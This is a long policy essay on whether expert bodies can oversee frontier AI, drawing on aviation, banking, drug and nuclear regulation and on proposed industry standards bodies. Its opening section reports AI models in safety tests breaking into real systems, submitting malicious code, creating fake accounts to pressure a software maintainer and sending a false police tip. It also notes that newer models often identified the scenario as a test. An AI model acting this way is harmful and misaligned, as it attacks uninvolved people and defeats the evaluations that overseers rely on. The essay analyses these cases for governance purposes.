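In several cases in 2026, including the Hugging Face attack, a safety test affected people outside it. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* criticises the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

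The AI Security Institute, a government tester, had similar trouble in July, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When staff later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. The institute published these results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their outputs also more often described the scenario as a test, so it is hard to know how much safer they are.

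These incidents count seriously against the testers' competence. Keeping a hacking test off the internet is a basic precaution, and several of the field's most expert organisations failed to do it. A body that tests dangerous models needs to know how to contain a test safely as well as how to design a good one, and these are different skills. It would also make sense for someone outside the testing team to check the containment before a test begins, since the people who set up a network are likely to miss their own mistakes.

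The record on candour is better, though mixed. Anthropic and the institute both published detailed accounts that made them look bad, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But some disclosures were slow. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Most of these incidents became public because the organisations responsible chose to report them or told the victims. There may be others that nobody noticed or admitted, and finding them would require an outsider with access to the testing records.

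### The search for a yardstick

A body that wants to limit AI's capability needs a way to measure it. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

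Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

For instance, if a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a capability limit would be a minimum perplexity that models could not go below without further safeguards.

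The measure is attractive because a company can calculate it during training, before the model has done anything dangerous, and because it changes smoothly, whereas a benchmark stops being informative once models reach the top score. OpenAI had just published a record of how well its models predict text, but the measurement used the company's internal code, so outsiders can't repeat it.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He had three main objections:

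- Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models could predict text equally well and still differ greatly in their ability to carry out a long task.
- It is easy to game. A developer could, for example, keep text like the test passages out of the training data, which would make the model look weaker than it is.
- It would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results. This can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company at the limit would have an obvious way round it.

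The third objection is the most serious, because it would apply even if every company measured perplexity honestly. Companies also use reinforcement learning to train models to pursue goals over many steps, an ability that worries people who fear losing control of AI. A strict limit on perplexity could therefore speed up progress on this ability while slowing less worrying kinds of progress.

Kaplan's objections are weaker when perplexity is used as an early warning. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is also a crude measure of danger, useful mainly for deciding which models to examine first. A fall in perplexity could likewise prompt tests of what the model can do, including tests after reinforcement learning. The body would still need experts to interpret those tests, and would have to revise its measures as companies learned to work around them.

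## How have expert regulators of other dangerous technologies performed?

Expert regulators of aircraft, banks, drugs and nuclear power have much longer records than any AI institute, and official inquiries have examined some of their worst mistakes in detail. Some regulators approved things that turned out to be dangerous, while critics accuse others of blocking things that would have saved lives. In the 1970s, biologists also tried to govern their own research.

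### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) links both crashes to MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the plane meets the air, and that sensor gave false readings on both flights. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

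As with the 747-400, the FAA left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (JURIST, 2020) reports that House investigators called this "conflicted representation" and listed it among five main factors. Good Morning America reported that the investigators also found Boeing had not classed MCAS as safety-critical, so the software was not examined as closely and airlines did not have to give pilots extra training. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change.

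After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the plane keep flying even though it knew the risk of more crashes. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the fault, and it did not ground the planes while Boeing rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia three months later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had.

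The House committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". Democratic staff wrote its report, but the inspector general's separate finding supports its complaint that FAA engineers lacked essential information. Even when the agency's technical experts had the information, FAA managers sometimes overruled them, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

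Stephen Dickson, who led the FAA during the investigation, denied that the certification system was broken, and he had a point. Between February 2009 and January 2025, US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person, and manufacturers' employees did much of the certification throughout that time. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. The crashes are a stronger argument against letting a company decide which parts of its product are critical than against delegating routine checks.

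Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the rules. The House committee thought this made matters worse, because it meant that a model could satisfy every rule and still have two crashes in five months.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had much more of the relevant information. The bank served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and put most of the new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

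The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own 2023 review lists what its supervisors had noticed and when they acted.

| Date | What the supervisors found or did |
|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Rated management satisfactory every year, despite repeated weaknesses in how it handled risk |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, but kept that rating satisfactory |
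| May 2022 | Told the bank that its risk-management programme was "not effective" |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Issued a formal finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk |
| February 2023 | Named the bank in a briefing to the Fed's governors as an example of serious risk |
| March 2023 | Had spent over seven months drafting an enforcement agreement, and had not delivered it when the bank failed |

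When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings against it, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors were less well informed than that number suggests. About a dozen of the findings on the Federal Reserve's list concern computer systems and data security, and only one concerns interest-rate risk. EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) reports that supervisors raised 54 matters in all but never ordered the bank to change its holdings of securities.

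Expert staff at the Fed in Washington also checked the work of the San Francisco office, which supervised the bank. They rated the office's work "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022, and praised the team's "superior ability". But they helped decide the ratings of large banks, so they were partly judging their own decisions.

The reasons the supervisors were so slow are still in dispute. The 2023 review blamed a habit of waiting for consensus, pressure from senior officials to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting, and looser rules that followed a 2018 law. Under the old rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. Fed staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review in under seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that they had the benefit of hindsight.

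Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later hired a consulting firm, Starling, to re-examine the Fed's supervision of SVB. She announced its preliminary findings in September. According to Once's *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026), Starling found that examiners had thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly, and that the looser rules, which Bowman had voted for, were not to blame. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling seemed to have close links to the former official who designed those rules. Starling's second report, on 30 November, described recurring problems that did not depend on particular officials or policies, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026).

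Each review reached a conclusion that suited the official who ordered it, so the points they agree on deserve the most weight. Both found that supervisors knew of serious weaknesses long before the collapse and acted too slowly. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a review after the 2008 financial crisis had already described deference to banks and delay caused by the search for consensus, yet both habits persisted.

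### Thalidomide and the drug lag

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) owes much of its reputation to keeping thalidomide off the market. In September 1960 a company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. By law at the time, a drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected within 60 days. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time.

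Kelsey thought the evidence that thalidomide was safe was poor, and a letter in a British medical journal had linked the drug to nerve damage, but she did not know that it caused birth defects. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had connected it to severe defects in newborn babies. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but the United States had fewer than 20 confirmed cases at the time, from trial samples and pills bought abroad. By insisting on good evidence, Kelsey had protected people from a danger she had not foreseen.

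In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half, and he saw little sign that the missing drugs were mainly useless ones. He concluded that the law cost patients more than it saved them. That year the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the US with Britain and found that many useful drugs had reached British patients first, a delay that became known as the drug lag.

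New drugs were becoming scarcer in Britain too, so the 1962 law can't explain the whole fall. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that the productivity of drug research had dropped in both countries, but more steeply in the US, which suggests regulation was one cause among several. A delay in approving drugs can also spare patients harm. Practolol, a heart drug, reached Britain in 1970, and critics of the FDA wanted it for Americans. It turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

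Better evidence came after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster approval under this system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had taken no more than about 56,000. The lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss, although the count omits harm that nobody has traced to a drug. The FDA therefore seems to have been too slow on balance before 1992, partly because it had too few staff. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

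### Nuclear licensing

Critics make a similar charge against the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. This was mostly because electricity companies had largely stopped applying, not because the commission refused them. Demand for power was growing more slowly, borrowing was expensive, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had frightened the public and led to costly new rules.

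Getting approval is still expensive. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing the application to certify its first design. It applied at the end of 2016 and received certification in January 2023. That November, NuScale and its first customer cancelled their planned power plant as costs rose, so certification was not the only obstacle.

The harm from not building a reactor depends on what generates the power instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, mostly because it replaced coal. If that is roughly right, regulation probably caused deaths each time it prevented a reactor from being built, but nobody knows how many reactors it prevented.

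In July 2024 the ADVANCE Act ordered the Commission to rewrite its mission statement. Licensing must now be efficient and must not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Supporters thought that a regulator responsible only for safety would ignore the harm caused by delay, while critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists feared pressure to compromise safety.

It will be hard to tell who was right. If the new mission doubled the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of getting through ten years without one would fall only from about 99% to 98%. But quicker approvals would be obvious within a few years, so the law would look like a success whether or not it had made accidents more likely.

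### Asilomar

In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and colleagues publicly asked other scientists to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that harmful bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 a larger group, almost all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California and proposed matching each experiment's safety precautions to its estimated risk.

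*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, released guidelines based largely on the proposals. That same evening, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing, and the city set up a board that spent months questioning scientists from Harvard and MIT. In February 1977 the city adopted stricter rules than the NIH's, including regular inspections, and it still became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

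The 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on precautions that allowed recombinant DNA experiments to continue. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, and Paul Berg, one of the conference's organizers, wrote in 2008 that researchers had since carried out countless experiments without a reported incident. This record could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was small all along.

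The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. That made agreement easier, but the Soviet Union was secretly building a huge weapons programme at the time and later used genetic engineering in it. Scientists who choose their own agenda tend to choose questions they can answer, which may not be the ones that matter most.

The guidelines were also enforceable because the NIH could withdraw its grants, but they did not bind private companies. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so a similar agreement among AI scientists would be much harder to enforce.

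### Why blame is lopsided

Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives in its first year and kill 100 patients through a side effect. Approving it would save a net 900 lives. But doctors can trace the 100 deaths to the drug, and a congressional committee can ask who approved it. If the FDA takes another year, 1,000 people die of their disease, and their families don't know that the drug would have saved them. An official who expects 20 times as much blame for each death from the side effect as for each death from the delay expects twice as much blame in total for approving the drug as for waiting, and so has a personal reason to wait.

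The usual explanation for why regulators wrongly block products is that officials risk less by doing nothing. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners also thought it safer to wait, and as a result the bank was wrongly allowed to carry on. The outcomes differed because the law keeps a product off the market until officials license it, but lets a supervised company operate until they intervene.

For AI, a regulator's powers may therefore matter as much as its staff's caution. Cautious officials at the EU AI Office would tend to leave dangerous models on sale, because they have to find grounds before acting against a model. If they had the power to license models, they would tend to hold back safe ones.

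Regulators can also face more blame for delaying a product than for approving an unsafe one. A company that loses money every week will complain loudly about a delay, but the passengers who will die in a future crash can't complain because they don't know who they are. This may help explain why the FAA, which must approve each new type of aircraft, cleared the Boeing 737 MAX. Patients can also push for faster decisions, as AIDS activists did when they protested against slow drug trials.

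One remedy is to make officials account for doing nothing. *Once* reports that the Fed now requires its examination teams to send their leaders a monthly list of every matter they were unsure whether to act on. AI evaluators could do the same with ambiguous test results. If a model later caused harm, an inquiry could then see who had noticed the warning signs and why they did not act on them.

### Disasters that never happened

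Thalidomide is unusual because other countries sold the drug, which revealed the harm Kelsey had prevented in the United States. If Europe had also refused it, Americans might remember her, if at all, as an official who held up a sedative over missing paperwork. Most good decisions to block something are hard to recognize as good, because no one sees the disaster they prevented.

The same problem distorts any list of regulators' failures. The House spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX, but nobody holds an inquiry into a plane that flew safely because an FAA engineer asked for a change. The Fed normally keeps its supervisors' findings confidential, so the public rarely hears about a bank that fixed a problem in time. These cases are good evidence of how expert bodies fail but weak evidence of how often they do.

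Some of the missing evidence is recoverable. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, which reveal dangers that have not yet caused a crash. Comparisons between countries or periods can also help, as they did with the drug lag.

Frontier AI may allow another kind of comparison, because rival companies often reach similar abilities within months of each other. If a regulator blocks one company's model and another company releases an equally capable one elsewhere, the effects of that release are evidence about whether the block was right. The evidence is imperfect, since the delay may have given people time to prepare.

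### What carries over to AI

The problem of private expertise applies most directly to AI, since an AI regulator will depend on developers much as the FAA depended on Boeing. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should decide for itself which model abilities are critical, and require companies to report any change to a model that officials have already assessed.

AI catastrophes would also be rare, so an AI regulator would need to learn from near misses, such as tests that escape onto the internet, instead of waiting for a disaster to reveal its mistakes.

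Settled standards gave the older regulators a large advantage. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, and a drug trial can measure whether patients recover. AI evaluators lack such standards, so they may do worse than the FAA or the FDA even with equally good staff. Even an established measure can fail when what it measures changes. One standard ratio made Silicon Valley Bank's funding look stable because it counted the large, uninsured deposits that customers later withdrew.

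The FDA's power also depends on companies needing its approval before they can market a drug. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* points out that AI has no such industry-wide requirement, and that it is unclear who would have to meet one, since many companies build AI only for their own use or adapt someone else's model. Requiring approval at the point of sale would also fail to cover harm done during testing, as in the Hugging Face attack.

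Finally, the older technologies change more slowly than AI. A drug is the same molecule ten years after its approval, whereas a developer can update an AI model every few weeks. NuScale's six-year wait was costly, but its reactor design was still worth certifying at the end. An AI model would be obsolete long before then, so a review that long would amount to a ban. Lenient oversight can also be too slow. In the seven months the Fed spent drafting its agreement with Silicon Valley Bank, an AI company could release a more capable model and begin testing the next.

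## Can an expert body stay independent of the AI companies?

The FAA left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees, partly because it would have needed thousands more staff to do the work itself. An AI regulator would also be short of specialists, and it would oversee some of the richest companies in the world. The usual fear is that the industry would capture its regulator. Capture can come from lobbying, dependence on the industry's information, job offers or a shared way of thinking, but it seldom involves bribes. A remedy for one cause may do nothing about the others.

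### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and get it written for their own benefit, because rules can keep competitors out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new major carriers since 1938.

Stigler thought that a few people who each gain a lot organise more easily than many who each lose a little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $6 each and earns five companies $100 million each. The total losses exceed the gains, but hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save $6, while each company could spend $50 million on lobbying and still profit. People have much more than $6 at stake in an AI catastrophe, so they have more reason to organise. But the danger to them is uncertain, whereas a company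 knows what a delayed launch will cost it.

Regulators can also go wrong without lobbying if most of their information comes from the industry. Suppose a developer hands over 40 accurate test results but leaves out the two that worried its staff. Officials will probably reach the conclusion the company wants.

Officials who hope to work for a company have a reason to please it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But David Lucca and colleagues found in 2014 that more US bank regulators moved to private jobs when enforcement was strict. This suggests banks hired regulators more for their knowledge of the rules than as a reward for leniency. The effect of job prospects on officials therefore depends on what employers are looking for.

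Finally, officials may come to think like the people they regulate, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tended to trust bankers because they admired them, moved in the same circles and saw them as people like themselves. AI officials and company researchers often share a background too. The UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left for Anthropic in 2025. A shared outlook doesn't always favour the companies' profits, since some of their researchers are among the people most worried about AI.

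### How much evidence a charge of capture needs

It is easy to call a regulator captured whenever it makes a decision that the industry likes. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss conclude that scholars often make the charge on thin evidence. They think an accuser should do three things:

- say what the public interest required
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
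- show that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused the move

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows why the last step matters. In a chapter of the same book, Christopher Carrigan argues that the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had largely done what politicians wanted, which was to expand drilling and collect revenue from it. Many people had instead blamed the spill on the industry's capture of the agency, and some of its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies.

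By this standard, the US AI centre's duty to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology doesn't prove that AI companies have captured the centre. The duty suits them, but the Trump administration assigned it and may have had its own reasons.

Carpenter and Moss also think capture is usually a matter of degree and that good design can limit it. A partly captured regulator may still protect the public better than no regulator, so evidence of industry influence is often a reason to repair the regulator rather than abolish it.

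### Pay, staff and access

Public AI institutes can't match the companies' pay. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, and the main US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. Anthropic and OpenAI often offered researchers more than $300,000, plus shares. Some excellent people are drawn to an institute because they can study several rivals' models and influence policy, but they give up a lot of money to stay.

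The gap in total resources is far larger. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, 3,000 times the US centre's annual budget (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the scarcest resource of all is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and they increasingly work for private companies.

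The British and American institutes also depend on companies voluntarily giving them access to their models. A company that dislikes a report can be less helpful with the next model, and the institutes' staff know this. Nobody has shown that this dependence has softened a published finding, but that would be hard to show because the most likely effect is that testers don't ask certain questions in the first place.

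### How FINRA works

Several proposals would model an AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees about 3,300 American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds or runs to set and enforce rules for its members. Most of its income, more than $1 billion a year, comes from the firms. A firm that trades shares for the public generally has to join, so it can't escape the fees by leaving. FINRA can fine or suspend members, or bar them from the business.

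The board consists of the chief executive, industry governors and public governors, and the public governors must outnumber the industry ones. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats reserved for both small and large firms. Public governors can't have significant business ties to brokerages. But the Council on Foreign Relations article mentions a worry about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually pays less attention to the public.

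The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private American body with the power to keep AI models off the market would probably face a similar limit.

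FINRA's record shows that an industry regulator and the government agency overseeing it can both fail to stop the same fraud. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave FINRA's predecessor credible warnings that the financier Allen Stanford was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. According to a review that FINRA's board commissioned in 2009, staff did not pursue the matter properly, partly because they thought the certificates fell outside their authority. SEC staff had suspected Stanford since 1997. The fraud grew to about $7 billion before the SEC sued him in 2009.

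### From Hassabis's proposal to a Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous.

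Hassabis wrote that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted the government involved, and the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

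On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead with a new safety body without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would write rules for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing before release, set qualifications for auditors and turn the companies' earlier promises into specific practices. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. Some doubted that the US government's centre had the resources to do all the testing.

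Five days later, six companies signed an accord at the White House, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
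2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord adds an outside auditor at any company that didn't already have one. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord gives no public official the power to act on the report. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step but says it leaves other questions about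 governing frontier AI open.

| Arrangement | Who oversees it | Must companies take part? |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The SEC | Yes, by law |
| Hassabis's July proposal | The US government, as with FINRA | Not at first, but later as a condition of US release |
| Joint Commitment | Committees of the companies' own boards | No |
| Standards Authority, as reported | No government body | Undecided |

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Standards Authority had launched. In September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that nobody had set out what powers it would have to enforce its standards. Its planners modeled it on FINRA, but the reported design leaves out the SEC, so companies would have no legal duty to join and there would be no public check on the rules. That would make it closer to the Frontier Model Forum,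 an industry group from 2023. The Forum's *Our mission* says its operating board is made up of representatives of its member companies.

The list of possible leaders was a little more reassuring, because it included people from outside the companies, such as the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Joe Biden's former science adviser, Arati Prabhakar. But it also showed how closely AI companies, investors and government are connected. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He had been a White House AI adviser until June, and before that a partner at a venture capital firm. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's AI centre. The list was provisional, and 李 notes that the planners had not yet contacted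 everyone on it.

### When companies pay their own judges

Credit-rating agencies are the usual example of the risk in letting an industry pay for its own checks. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the big agencies began charging borrowers. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

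That figure doesn't show that the fees were to blame, because the agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. Better evidence comes from the 1970s, when Moody's switched to charging borrowers a few years before its rival Standard & Poor's did. John Jiang and colleagues found in 2012 that during those years Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's also charged borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

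A borrower could also switch to another agency if it expected a better grade there. FINRA's members can't do that, which makes it a safer model than the rating agencies, even though both are funded by industry. An AI body with compulsory fees would have the same advantage. But FINRA also has thousands of members. If three AI companies split the cost of a voluntary body equally, any one of them could cut its budget by a third by leaving.

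An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that who chooses an auditor matters a great deal. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

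The same could work for AI auditors. The Joint Commitment's four layers don't prevent a company from picking its own auditor. Even if the Standards Authority certified auditors, a company free to choose among them could look for a lenient one. Assigning auditors at random would remove that choice. Rechecking their work would be harder than in Gujarat, because two competent evaluators can disagree about what an AI test shows.

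### Do large companies want rules that hurt small ones?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. This is Stigler's argument applied to AI. If complying with a standard costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%. The large company may therefore gain from an expensive rule even if the rule does nothing for safety.

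Regulation can favor larger companies even when nobody intends it to. Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied how websites responded when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The sites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by 15%. They dropped the smaller ones first, which made the supplier market 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

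The evidence from AI is more mixed than Gomez's charge suggests. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea, and Meta and Nvidia are both large companies. The first assessments would also probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, so the costs would at first fall mainly on the companies that founded the body. Gomez also has an interest, because Cohere competes with those companies.

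The charge is more convincing when applied to who writes the rules. The Standards Authority would decide which models are capable enough to need assessment, and its founders could later lower the threshold to include a rival or design tests to suit their own way of working. A government could exempt small companies from the fees and give them seats on the board, as FINRA does, but it shouldn't exempt them from testing if their models are as dangerous as a large company's.

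### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators often need people inside the company to tell them where to look. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator who had heard those warnings in time could have asked about them.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, which reported both sides' accounts, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

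The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons, because a company needs to protect secrets even from people it works with. Korbak's account also implies that OpenAI allowed some contact with METR and objected to how it took place. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and decided the punishment. Whatever happened, a researcher at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer to tell an evaluator less.

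### What could protect an expert body

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only neutral money pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies could help pay for shared testing equipment. This would remove one conflict of interest, but most of the people who know enough to write the standards will have worked for the companies or hope to. Neutral money is also hard to find. Governments can cut their grants, and the large private donors in AI safety have strong views. A levy set in advance by law would be steadier, because neither a company nor a donor could withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

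Evaluators with guaranteed access, which the EU AI Office already has by law, would not have to stay on good terms with the companies. But officials can only ask for records they know or suspect exist.

Cooling-off periods bar officials from joining a company they have overseen until some time has passed. In the United States, a senior bank examiner who has recently overseen a bank must wait a year before working for it. A year is a long time in AI, and with so few frontier companies a ban could rule out most of the best jobs in the field. Good researchers might then refuse to join the regulator. Paying them with public money during the wait would help. Recruits who arrive from a company and still own its shares would have to sell them or stay out of decisions about that company, because cooling-off periods only cover officials who leave.

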